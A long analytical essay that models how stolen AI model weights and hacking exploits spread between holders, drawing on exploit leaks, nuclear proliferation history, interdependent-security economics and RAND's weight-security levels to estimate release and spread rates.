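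Two Chinese companies lost documents rather than hacking tools. In February 2024, someone posted more than 500 files from i-Soon, a hacking contractor for the Chinese police, security ministry and armed forces. The files contained chat logs, contracts and product manuals, and very little that anyone could run. In November 2025, reports described more than 12,000 documents from Knownsec, a Beijing security company with government clients, that had appeared briefly on GitHub before the site removed them. They included descriptions of hacking tools and lists of foreign targets.

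Neither of the two was a public release of a tool. Still, whoever could copy i-Soon's contracts and manuals may well have been able to copy its software too. According to a 2025 US indictment, i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the security and police ministries, and sold hacking methods as well as stolen data. If even a few of those bureaus received software to run on their own, i-Soon alone would have created more holders than the whole invented chain has.

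| Case | Known holders, in order | Time between them | Did it become public? | Who lost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | The company and its customers; an intruder | Unknown | Yes, July 2015 | Contractor, to an outsider |
| EternalBlue | NSA; Shadow Brokers | Over five years at the NSA; eight months from the group's first post to publication | Yes, April 2017 | State agency, by an unknown route |
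| i-Soon | The company; an unknown person | Unknown | Documents only, February 2024 | Contractor, possibly to an insider |
| Williams's components | Trenchant; Williams; a Russian broker | Up to three years before the thefts came to light | Not as far as anyone has reported | Contractor, to its general manager |
| Coruna | Developer (reportedly Trenchant); a surveillance company's customer; suspected Russian spies; criminals in China | About ten months from the first user to the last | Nearly: criminals sent it to any iPhone that visited | Unknown |
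| DarkSword | Unknown developer; a group attacking Saudi users; PARS Defense; suspected Russian spies | Under two months between the three users; public after four and a half | Yes, March 2026 | Probably the Russian group, through use |
| Knownsec | The company; an unknown person | Unknown | Documents only, November 2025 | Contractor, by an unknown route |

Contractors account for four of the seven losses, or five if Coruna came from Trenchant. That isn't enough to conclude that contractors are riskier than agencies, because there may be more contractors, and a state can hide a loss by one of its own agencies more easily than a company can hide a public trial or a stolen archive.

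The times in the table are also inexact, because they run from one sighting to the next and a holder may have had the tool long before anyone saw it. One DarkSword version used in November 2025 did not account for phone software that Apple had released two months earlier, so Google's researchers suspect that it was written months before it was used. The real gaps between holders could be longer or shorter than the recorded ones.

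### Using a tool can give it away

Attackers have to send an exploit to its target, and the target, or anyone monitoring the connection, may keep a copy. Google got its first pieces of Coruna this way, and later the complete kit. Google is therefore a holder too, though it presumably handles its copy carefully.

The same thing may have happened to the NSA. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had been using variants of NSA tools since March 2016, thirteen months before the Shadow Brokers published those tools. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack, although it couldn't rule out a theft. Two years later Check Point reported that a different Chinese group had cloned an NSA exploit for Windows as early as 2014. If both companies were right, the NSA had lost control of some tools years before the Shadow Brokers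 appeared, without anyone copying files from its servers.

Uren describes how this affects agencies' behavior. The NSA expects to need access to its most important targets for decades, so it weighs each use of an exploit against the risk that someone will discover it. The FBI usually needs evidence quickly, against less sophisticated targets, and may have to explain its methods in court. The NSA is therefore reluctant to share its best exploits with agencies that would risk exposing them in short-term operations. In terms of the series model, the NSA expects another agency's release rate to be higher than its own, even if that agency stores its copy just as safely.

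A holder's rate is the sum of two parts, one for storage and one for use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful agency attacks ten people a year and each attack has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the exploit. Use then adds about 5 percent a year on top of the risk of theft. If a criminal group uses the same exploit on 10,000 phones a year, each with a one in ten thousand chance of exposing it, the group has a 63 percent chance of exposing it within the year.

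Holders also seem to take less care of exploits as the exploits age. A fix makes an exploit less valuable, so its holders have less reason to protect it. Coruna reached the Russian group and then the criminals after Apple had fixed the flaws it used, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month after Microsoft's fix. DarkSword went onto GitHub only after the last fix for its flaws had come out. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and researchers may find old exploits easier to catch. But the cases are evidence against assuming that a holder's release rate always falls with time.

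### Why the known cases can't give a rate

A simple release rate for these histories is the number of releases divided by the number of holder-years. The three known users of DarkSword had it for a combined total of about twelve months before it became public, and the NSA and the Shadow Brokers had EternalBlue for a combined total of about six years. That makes two releases in about seven holder-years, or nearly 30 percent per holder per year.

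This estimate is far too high because the sample contains only tools that became public. Grimes's estimate for conspiracies had the same bias. For hacking tools, we can work out how large the bias is.

Suppose there are 1,000 secret tools, each with one holder, and an observer watches for ten years but sees only the tools that become public. The observer notes how many years each of those tools stayed secret and divides the number of releases by the sum of those years.

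| True release rate per year | Tools that become public in ten years | Average time until release | Rate the observer calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 5.5 years | 18% |
| 1% | 96 | 5.4 years | 18% |
| 10% | 651 | 4.6 years | 22% |

The true rate varies by a factor of a hundred, but the observer's estimate hardly changes because it depends almost entirely on how long the observer has been watching. When releases are rare, they are spread fairly evenly over the ten years, so the average is always about five and a half. The rows differ mainly in how many tools came out, and that number is only informative to someone who knows there were 1,000 to begin with.

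A second kind of selection occurs within each chain, because researchers are more likely to find careless holders. According to iVerify, both kits were discovered because the Russian group was careless with DarkSword and the Chinese criminals were careless with Coruna. A more disciplined group might have used the same code undetected for years, and Google suspects that DarkSword had further users, which implies that such groups exist. A chain reconstructed from sightings therefore tends to include too few holders and to make the typical holder look more careless than it is.

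### Attempts at a denominator

The calculation lacks a set of exploits chosen for some reason other than having leaked. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, published in 2017 by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, studied such a set. A private group that developed exploits had given the researchers data on more than 200, covering 2002 to 2016. The data included exploits because the group had them, regardless of what happened to them later.

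On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after its first discovery. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. A constant rate of disclosure would produce similar numbers. An average of 6.9 years implies a continuous rate of 1/6.9, or about 0.145 a year. At that rate, 20 percent of flaws would become public within a year and a half, and 25 percent would stay secret for more than nine and a half years.

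The figure of 0.145 is a rough ceiling on the release rate, because it covers every way a flaw can become public, including publication of the group's exploit. Most flaws become public because somebody else finds and reports them, so the group's own release rate per exploit was below 14 percent a year, and probably well below it. That rules out the 30 percent from the two famous cases, at least for holders like this one. This group is probably better run than most, since it is still in business after fourteen years and trusts researchers with its records.

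Counting exploits one at a time can also mislead, because thieves often take a whole collection, as the Shadow Brokers and the Hacking Team intruder did. The risks to the exploits in one collection are therefore strongly linked. An analyst can learn a lot about how long flaws last from two hundred exploits in one building, but for estimating the risk of theft, they are much closer to one holder than to two hundred.

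Also in 2017, *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in web browsers and the Android phone system, and looked for those that two parties had found separately. It estimated that a second party finds 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year, compared with RAND's estimate of 5.7 percent. The gap may be partly because Herr and colleagues studied popular programs whose makers pay for reports of flaws, so many people search the same code, whereas the private group had reason to look where others didn't. The paper also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-day exploits that defenders detect each year.

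That last estimate depends on how many flaws the government keeps, which is secret. In 2016 Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated from official statements that the number was probably in the dozens, though many people had assumed hundreds or thousands. Even an official count would help only a little, since it would leave out other states, the companies and the brokers.

### Rediscovery is not a leak

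The rediscovery figures can't be used as release rates, because no copy changes hands when a second researcher finds the same flaw. The first holder loses its exclusive knowledge of the flaw even if its security is perfect. The second researcher gets none of the first holder's code and has to write a new exploit.

The two risks respond differently to the number of holders as well. If the flaw has a continuous rate ρ (the Greek letter rho) of becoming public through rediscovery, and the holders' own release rates add up to Λ as before, the chance that the secret is out within *t* years is

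1 − e^(−(ρ + Λ)*t*)

Only Λ grows when somebody shares the exploit. If ρ is 0.06 a year, close to RAND's figure, and each holder's release rate is 0.01 a year, an invented number, the combined rate is 0.07 with one holder and 0.16 with ten. Ten times as many holders therefore make the combined rate only 2.3 times as high. An analyst who saw such secrets become public at 0.07 a year, and blamed only the single holder's bad security, would overestimate that holder's release rate by a factor of seven. The analyst would then predict a combined rate of 0.70 for ten such holders, more than four times the true figure.

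Rediscovery can also make an innocent holder look like the source of a leak. Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that had already appeared in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky uncovered in 2023. This overlap doesn't prove common authorship, because a skilled programmer could have written new code to use the flaws after Kaspersky exposed them. The comments in native English and the testimony of the former employees are better evidence of authorship.

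### A rough rate for agencies

Public releases, unlike leaks, are hard to miss, so the count of releases from state agencies should be fairly complete. The number of agencies with serious hacking arsenals is also much easier to guess than the number of exploits they hold.

Suppose ten agencies around the world have each held such an arsenal for twenty years. Both numbers are guesses for illustration. Two of the agencies, the NSA and the CIA, have had a large collection publicly released, if the CIA's loss, which was mostly documents, counts. That is two releases in 200 agency-years, or 1 percent per agency per year. With only two releases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent. The other eight agencies have had no known release in a combined 160 years, so the 3/*N* rule gives an upper limit of 1.9 percent per agency per year.

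Several things could shift this estimate. The two releases happened within a year of each other in one country, so they may have shared a cause, such as an intelligence workforce that had grown quickly after 2001. Some agencies may have lost tools that appeared in public without anyone recognising the owner, and the true number of arsenals could easily be five or thirty. A capable agency's release rate still seems more likely to be near 1 percent a year than near 0.01 or 20 percent. In the series model, ten agencies at 1 percent together have about a 10 percent chance of at least one release each year.

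The rate covers what happens after a theft as well as the agency's own mistakes. The chance that a theft ends in publication depends on who the thief is. Williams's buyer wanted to resell what it bought, so it had good reason to keep it off the internet. The Shadow Brokers, not the NSA, published EternalBlue, and they did so after failing to sell the tools they held.

There is no similar estimate for parties further down a chain. The Russian group had DarkSword for about four months before somebody posted what was probably its copy. It is unknown how many similar groups have held a comparable kit for years without losing it, and it may remain so, because careful users of hacking tools try not to be noticed.

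## Holders who create further holders

The estimate of a 10 percent yearly risk for ten agencies assumes that the number of agencies stays fixed. In the hypothetical chain, the intelligence agency's one stolen copy led to three more holders, and nothing stopped those three from creating others. A holder's *spread rate*, *b*, is the number of new holders it creates per year, whether by sharing the weights, selling them or losing a copy to a thief. Its release rate is *r*. Both are continuous rates, so they can be added across holders.

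### A formula for a growing group

Suppose one party has a copy, and every later holder has the same *b* and *r*. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that the weights are still secret *t* years later. We can find *S*(*t*) by considering a first interval of length *h*, short enough that at most one event can happen in it.

The holder may publish the weights, with probability *rh*, and then the secret is out. It may create a second holder, with probability *bh*. There are then two holders, each in the position the original holder was in at the start, and both they and everyone who gets a copy from them must keep quiet. If the two lines of holders are independent, the chance of that is *S* × *S*. Otherwise nothing happens and the chance is still *S*. Putting these together gives

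S(t + h) = bh·S(t)² + (1 − (b + r)h)·S(t)

Subtracting *S*(*t*) from both sides and dividing by *h* gives the speed at which the chance of secrecy changes:

dS/dt = bS² − (b + r)S

The equation is easier to solve for *u* = 1/*S*, which changes at the speed (*b* + *r*)*u* − *b*. A bank account behaves the same way if it pays interest at rate *b* + *r* and its owner withdraws *b* a year. The opening balance is 1, because the weights are certainly secret at the start. Part of that balance, *b*/(*b* + *r*), earns just enough interest to cover the withdrawals, so it never changes. The rest, *r*/(*b* + *r*), grows by compound interest. Adding the two parts after *t* years and turning the result upside down gives the chance of no public release:

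S(t) = (b + r) / (b + r·e^((b + r)t))

If *b* is zero, this becomes e^(−*rt*), the formula for a single holder. The table uses a release rate of 5 percent a year and a period of five years. All the rates are invented.

| New holders per holder per year | Average number of holders after five years, ignoring releases | Chance of release, no limit on holders | Chance of release, never more than five holders | Chance of release, no limit, but holders delete copies at a rate of 0.5 a year |
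|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 22% | 22% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 57% | 48% | 19% |
| 1 | 148 | 90% | 60% | 42% |

Skipping the derivation and putting the average number of holders into the series formula overstates the risk of release. For a spread rate of 1, the shortcut gives a 99.9 percent chance of release within five years, but the correct figure is 90 percent. A few chains that grow very fast pull up the average, while the chains that stay secret tend to be the slow ones. In the 10 percent of cases where the weights are still secret after five years, there are on average 19 holders, compared with 148 across all cases.

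Spread also makes better security less effective at delaying release. The median time until release is ln(2 + *b*/*r*)/(*b* + *r*) years, where *b* is the spread rate and *r* is the release rate. Without spread, cutting the release rate from 5 percent to 1 percent lengthens that time from 14 years to 69. With a spread rate of 1, the same cut lengthens it only from 2.9 years to 4.6, because the growing number of holders soon offsets the lower risk from each one. Halving the spread rate while leaving the release rate at 5 percent lengthens it almost as much, to 4.5 years.

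### Limits and deletions

No group of holders can keep growing at these speeds, because only so many parties want the weights and can get them. If there are never more than five holders, the risk is at most 1 − e^(−0.05 × 5 × 5), or 71 percent, which is the risk when all five have copies from the first day. The table's figures for a group that starts with one holder are lower because the group takes time to reach five.

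The limit on the number of holders is hard to estimate for real weights. Few parties can run a large model, but others may want the files to sell. The limit may also rise with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, presents an economic framework in which actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, and falling costs steadily increase the number who want it. As costs fall, however, these actors may find it cheaper to reproduce the capability than to buy stolen weights.

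Deletion makes a bigger difference than a limit does. Suppose each holder deletes its copy at a rate *a*, and let *x* be the chance that a chain starting from one holder never leads to a release. The holder's first act is to delete the copy, to create another holder or to publish, with chances in the proportions *a* to *b* to *r*. After a deletion the secret is safe, after a new holder it stays safe with chance *x* × *x*, and after publication it is lost. So

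x = (a + bx²) / (a + b + r)

and the smaller solution is the right one. With half a new holder and half a deletion per holder per year, *x* is 0.73. The chance that the weights ever become public is then 27 percent. Without deletion it is 100 percent.

The mathematicians Karlin and Tavaré derived the full formula for processes of this kind, which combine growth, loss and a single fatal event, for use in genetics. The five-year figures in the table's last column come from this formula, as restated in *Stochastic Ordering for Birth-Death Processes with Killing* (Hsiau, Chen and Yao, 2020). The paper also proves that starting with more holders never makes a release come later, provided that the combined release rate doesn't fall as the number of holders rises. This is true however fast the holders multiply or delete their copies.

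Karlin and Tavaré's formula also includes a term for newcomers who arrive from outside at a steady rate. With stolen weights, these newcomers could be new thieves stealing from the laboratory, which keeps its own copy. If one new thief succeeds every ten years on average, and each theft starts a chain with a 27 percent chance of ending in release, the long-run rate is 2.7 percent a year and eventual release is certain again. A state whose partners did wipe their disks would still have gained a lot of time.

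### When governments pass things on

The best historical evidence on sharing between governments concerns nuclear weapons. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) collected cases from 1945 to 2000 in which one state gave another "sensitive nuclear assistance": help designing a bomb, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building a plant that could make it. He found no support in the data for economic motives and concluded that strategic motives mattered most.

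He set out the reasoning in a 2010 talk, also called *Exporting the Bomb*. A state strong enough to invade another country loses a lot if that country gets the bomb, because its threats are no longer credible. A state that could never have invaded loses little, and may gain if the new weapon constrains a stronger rival. Governments are therefore more likely to help countries get the bomb if they have no power over them or share an enemy with them. They are less likely to help anyone if they depend on a superpower for protection, since superpowers try to stop such help.

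France helped Israel with its nuclear program between 1959 and 1965, when both were at odds with Nasser's Egypt. The Soviet Union gave China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. China tested a bomb in 1964, and from 1981 it gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design. Pakistan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea through Khan's network. The Soviet Union had chosen to help China, but it had no say in whether Pakistan supplied Libya. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) describes much of the history of proliferation as a chain of such cases.

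Kroenig's list allows a rough estimate of the spread rate. Twelve states received sensitive nuclear assistance, and two of them, China and Pakistan, later supplied three states each. The time from each recipient's first assistance to 2000 adds up to about 260 country-years. Six transfers in that time is a spread rate of about 0.02 per recipient per year, less than a twentieth of the lower rate in the table.

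This estimate is probably too low for weights. A nuclear transfer could take years and a staff of engineers, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was working. An ally could receive weights in an afternoon. Kroenig also counted only transfers between states, so the estimate leaves out sharing within a country, such as the handovers from the agency to the company and on to the contractor. His reasons why states share nuclear technology apply unevenly to weights. Nobody knows whether having a frontier model would deter an invasion, so a strong state may not mind a weak one getting it, but a shared enemy seems as good a reason to share a model as a bomb design.

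Eliza Gheorghe puts more weight on commerce. In *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market*, she argues that without a cartel to restrain them, suppliers compete harder as their number grows, and buyers can play them off against one another. If that is right, the spread rate rises with the number of holders, and the formula with a constant *b* underestimates the growth. Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* divides the history into a competitive market until 1974, a regulated one until 1990 and a tightly controlled one after that. Kroenig's list fits this only in part. Four states received their first sensitive assistance in the competitive period, six in the shorter regulated period and two afterwards. But the outcome Gheorghe wants to explain is getting a bomb, and none of the six got one.

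An allied state that receives weights as a gift has reasons not to pass them on, since it may want more gifts and the giver may find out. But its friends and enemies may differ from the giver's, so it may also have reasons to share them. With nuclear weapons technology, China did not supply Pakistan until some twenty years after Soviet help had ended, whereas Pakistan was supplying others within about a year of the end of China's help.

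### Agencies and armed forces

Intelligence agencies and military commands have more recent experience of sharing secrets that are easy to copy. The National Interest's *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons* explains that even close allies keep their exploits to themselves because each government fears a recipient will expose an exploit by using it. The NSA has the same fear about other agencies. NATO members therefore offer the alliance "sovereign cyber effects", in which a government promises a result, such as disabling a given network, without disclosing how it would achieve it. The article reports that at least nine states had signed up.

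That reason for secrecy does not apply to model weights. An ally can run a stolen model without making the thief's copy any worse, so a government that refuses to share exploits might still share weights. Sharing them would end its lead over the ally and perhaps reveal how it got the model. But as the NATO arrangement suggests, it could instead run the model for its allies, which would help them without creating new holders.

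An intelligence agency has strong reasons at first to keep stolen weights to itself. Every recipient is another party that knows about the theft, and the agency's source inside the laboratory may still be in place. Yet the agency may have to share the weights to get much use out of them, as in the invented chain, and other parts of the government will ask for them once they hear of its success. Sharing is also more attractive for spying than for sabotage. According to The National Interest, allies who spy on the same targets need to avoid running into each other, and the supplier of a tool can often benefit from what the recipient collects with it.

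A military command wants an advantage over a particular enemy, so it has reason to keep the weights from anyone who might pass them on. But some of its units must be able to work when their connection to headquarters fails, so they need their own copies. These units become new holders if they set their own rules.

### Companies, proxies and criminals

A national AI company that gets stolen weights may gain little from selling access to them. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief could not undercut the original developer, which has more chips and lower costs, and that if the stolen model was unreleased, the developer would probably respond by releasing its own best model. Selling access openly would also reveal the theft. The company does best by using the model privately, for its own research or for the state, which gives it a reason to keep the weights to itself. The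 risk that the weights will spread comes from its ordinary business. It hires contractors, its engineers leave for competitors, and if it normally publishes the weights of its own models, it may one day publish one that it built from the stolen files.

Contractors make money by selling the same thing more than once. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, the cyber conflict researcher Max Smeets distinguishes exclusive from non-exclusive sales of exploits. Non-exclusive copies, like the one Hacking Team bought, are cheaper, but even a buyer who pays for exclusivity can't be certain that the broker won't resell. The CIA had bought four of its fourteen exploits for Apple's phone software, according to documents that WikiLeaks published. A contractor that hopes for repeat business from a government has good reason to keep its promises, and Smeets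 thinks long-standing relationships do reduce the risk. But the Atlantic Council's *Surveillance Technology at the Fair* warns that when a firm sells to both NATO members and their adversaries, all of its customers should worry. The Atlantic Council also says that commercial sales have helped start hacking programmes in states that could not get tools from friendly intelligence services.

A proxy group that passed the weights on could offend the state that protects it and would lose an edge over rival gangs. But its members come and go, often work for more than one group, and can trade a copy for something they need. A criminal who bought the weights has no protector to offend and wants to recover the money. Coruna passed from spies to criminals, which suggests that criminals do buy exploits.

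Smeets also describes a "use it or lose it" problem, in which the owner of an exploit that others may have too is tempted to use it quickly, before somebody makes it useless. A holder of stolen weights would instead be tempted to sell them. A criminal who suspects that three other people are offering the same file will expect the price to fall, and will presumably sell early and cheaply. Once the price is close to zero, the seller loses little by posting the files publicly. The Shadow Brokers published their tools after failing to find buyers. A crowded market could therefore raise the release rate as well as the spread rate.

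These motives suggest that the spread rate is low for the agency that stole the weights and rises as the weights pass to later holders, but only the figures for states are based on anything like a count.

### Who pays for a leak

In December 1988 a bomb exploded on Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. It was in a suitcase checked in at Malta and transferred through Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airline baggage to analyse situations in which one party's safety depends on how careful the others are.

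In one example, two airlines are deciding whether to screen the bags they check in. Without screening, an airline has a 0.2 chance of losing a plane to one of its own bags, and a loss costs 1,000. It also has a 0.1 chance of passing on a bag that destroys the other airline's plane. These illustrative numbers are far higher than any real ones. If the other airline screens, screening is worth 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. If the other doesn't, screening is worth only 180, because one time in ten a bag from the other airline would destroy the plane anyway.

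If screening costs 185, each airline will screen only if the other does, so it is stable for both to screen or for neither to. If it costs 250, neither will screen whatever the other does, and each can expect to lose 280. They would be better off if both paid the 250.

Kunreuther and Heal find that the problem is worse on a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. Holders of a secret are in much the same position, since a release by any of them costs all of them the secret. If *p* is a holder's own chance of releasing the weights, *L* is its loss from a release and *Q* is the chance that at least one of the others releases them, then perfect security is worth

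p × L × (1 − Q)

to that holder. As the number of careless holders grows, *Q* approaches 1 and the value of security approaches zero. Suppose, for illustration, that ten holders each have a 5 percent chance of releasing the weights per year. Over five years the chance that the other nine all keep the secret is about 10 percent, so perfect security is worth a tenth of what it would be worth to a sole holder. Sagan's guards shirked because they relied on one another, whereas a holder here may neglect its copy because it expects the others to fail.

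Dilution of this kind affects even a holder that would suffer badly from a release. Many holders would not suffer badly, because most of the loss falls on others. Suppose the state that stole the weights would lose 100 from a release and one of its contractors would lose 2, and the contractor could spend 1 to cut its chance of releasing them from 20 to 5 percent. Ignoring the chance that another holder releases them, that reduction is worth 15 to the state and 0.3 to the contractor, so the contractor won't pay for it. The original developer and the public may lose far more than either, but the contractor has no reason to count their losses.

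Kunreuther and Heal discuss several ways to discourage carelessness. A court can hold the careless party liable, a government can fine it or subsidise protection, a single insurer can cover everybody, and an industry association can refuse to deal with members who break its rules. A state could pay for its own contractors' security and inspect them, but it can't inspect a buyer it has never heard of who got the weights from a proxy group. Liability also requires knowing who was at fault. Investigators took months to trace the suitcase that held the Lockerbie bomb, and identical copies of a file provide less evidence than wreckage.

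A holder may also protect itself in a way that doesn't help the group. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a visible burglar alarm sends the burglar to the neighbours. The alarm's owner keeps their belongings, but if an agency's defences send a thief to its contractor, the thief gets the same weights and becomes another holder the agency has to worry about.

Each holder's protection is worth more when the others are protected, so improvements by a few holders can make it worthwhile for the rest to improve too. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to unequal parties and to events that can happen only once, such as a public release, and gives conditions under which a change by some parties leads the others to follow. A state that controls the main holders might start such a cascade. If it does nothing, weak protection by some holders can instead discourage the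 others from protecting their copies.

### Whether the thief's own interest is enough

A state that has stolen a frontier model has a strong interest in keeping it secret. Publishing the weights would end its advantage over everyone who lacks the model, might expose the theft, and would give the model to the state's other enemies, including terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that publishing weights capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then use them.

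This is a good reason to expect a low release rate from the agency that carried out the theft, but a weaker one further along the chain, where holders lose less from a release and may already share the advantage with many others. Individuals can also act against their organisation's interest, as Trenchant's general manager did when he sold its exploits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that some people inside AI organisations might release weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology, and someone at a thief's contractor could believe the same. Thieves also lack the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, encourage developers to deploy their models safely.

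Suppose, with invented numbers again, that self-interest makes the agency so careful that its release rate is only 1 percent a year. If it never shares the weights, the chance of release from its copy over five years is 5 percent. If it instead creates one new holder every five years on average, and each of those has a release rate of 5 percent a year and never passes the weights on, the chance rises to 15 percent. If each later holder also creates one more holder a year, the chance rises to 37 percent. The agency's own release rate is 1 percent a year in all three cases.

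## What changes when the secret is a model's weights

Almost all the evidence on how often states lose secrets or pass them on comes from nuclear technology and hacking tools. The much shorter record for model weights contains two well-known public releases, both of copies the developer had itself distributed, and one prominent case of unauthorised use.

### No confirmed theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in the following year. In July 2026 the US government accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of covertly copying an Anthropic model to build its own Kimi K3. *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, identifies the alleged method as distillation, which was also the alleged method in a September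 warning reported by eSecurity Planet. So even if the accusation is true, Anthropic's weights have no new holder.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose an observer sees a 50 percent chance that some state has stolen a frontier model, and thinks a theft would have had a 10 percent chance of coming to light by now. Hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate only to 47 percent. The lack of any known public release of a stolen frontier model is much better evidence that none has happened, since a download that anyone can find is hard to miss. If stolen copies exist, their holders have probably kept them off the internet so far.

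Companies that handle frontier models have had other breaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres, so it probably holds their weights, but nobody has reported that the intruders reached any weights.

### Five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their skill and resources, and defines a security level for each group. A system at a given level can probably stop that level's group and all weaker ones. The last column of the table is guesswork about the invented chain of holders.

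| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence | Who in the invented chain might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified | The proxy group, at best |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | Not specified | The contractor, if it is well run |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | 2 | The laboratory, and perhaps the company |
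| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state hackers | 4 | The agency |
| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 | Nobody yet |

The layers work like backup systems in engineering, because a theft succeeds only if all of them fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that each layer has a one in five chance of failing against a given attacker. Two layers would then both fail 4 percent of the time, four layers 0.16 percent, and eight layers about once in 400,000 attempts. This assumes the layers fail independently. If there is a 1 percent chance that an administrator who can switch off every layer is dishonest, the chance that they all fail can't go below 1 percent, however many layers there are.

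In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that some of the measures might take five years to develop. At that level, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection except when the model is in production use. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

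They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the number is in the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If each authorised person has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of taking a copy (an invented rate), the series formula gives a 1.5 percent yearly chance that at least one of 30 people does so, and a 39 percent chance for 1,000 people.

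Laboratories describe their security in general terms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some commit to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to level 3, while others have made no public commitment. Anthropic's May 2025 standard was of the more demanding kind, but it did not cover highly targeted attacks by states.

The most recent evidence is second-hand. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. The difference matters because a company below level 3 can't be confident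 of stopping criminals or its own employees. On either account, a capable state that made a serious effort would have a good chance of getting the weights.

A contractor that takes no special care is at level 1. RAND equates that level with an average technology company using only widely available security tools, and considers it unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers. A firm that works for an intelligence agency should do better, but the threat model for level 2 leaves out insiders. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, and an insider robbed Trenchant. A proxy group may be very good at breaking into other people's systems but not at protecting its own, and it can hardly run background checks on its members.

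Stolen weights may be hard to keep secret in the thief's own country. RAND warns that organisations have a much harder time securing weights where the intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. If a contractor in such a country held the weights, a rival agency of its own government might steal a copy, which would add a holder.

A laboratory at level 3 keeps out most thieves except states, and a state has good reasons to keep what it steals secret. Nearly anyone could steal from a contractor at level 1, including people who would post the files immediately. So poor security further along the chain increases the number of thefts and makes the average thief more likely to release the weights.

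RAND's levels measure how well an organisation resists theft, not whether it will sell its copy, give it to a friend or publish it. A holder at level 4 could therefore still have a high spread rate.

### Copies and access for outsiders

Developers sometimes give a model's weights to new holders on purpose. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023, and gave the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody put the files on a public file-sharing network, and the link spread from the message board 4chan. Within days, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then it could not find them all.

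Turning this into a release rate requires the number of recipients. If 100 researchers or institutions had the files for the whole week, they held them for a combined 1.9 holder-years, and one release in that time implies a continuous rate of about 0.5 per holder per year. With 1,000 recipients, the rate would be 0.05. Both figures are probably too high for other cases, because LLaMA is famous for having leaked. The recipients also had little reason to guard the files closely, since Meta had described the model openly and was giving it to anyone who qualified.

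In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a strong model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people who tried it suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model. He did not demand its removal, but suggested that the poster consider giving credit. Mensch said Mistral had finished the main training in late September 2023, so the customer had kept its copy private for four months at most.

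In both cases the copy that became public seems to have come from a lawful holder that the developer had chosen. A laboratory therefore has its own spread rate, independent of theft. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection, including outside organisations that run the model independently on their own premises, and each of these customers is a holder.

The third case involves access to a model rather than a copy of its weights. The Next Web reported that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic offered a preview to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so they could secure their own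 systems.

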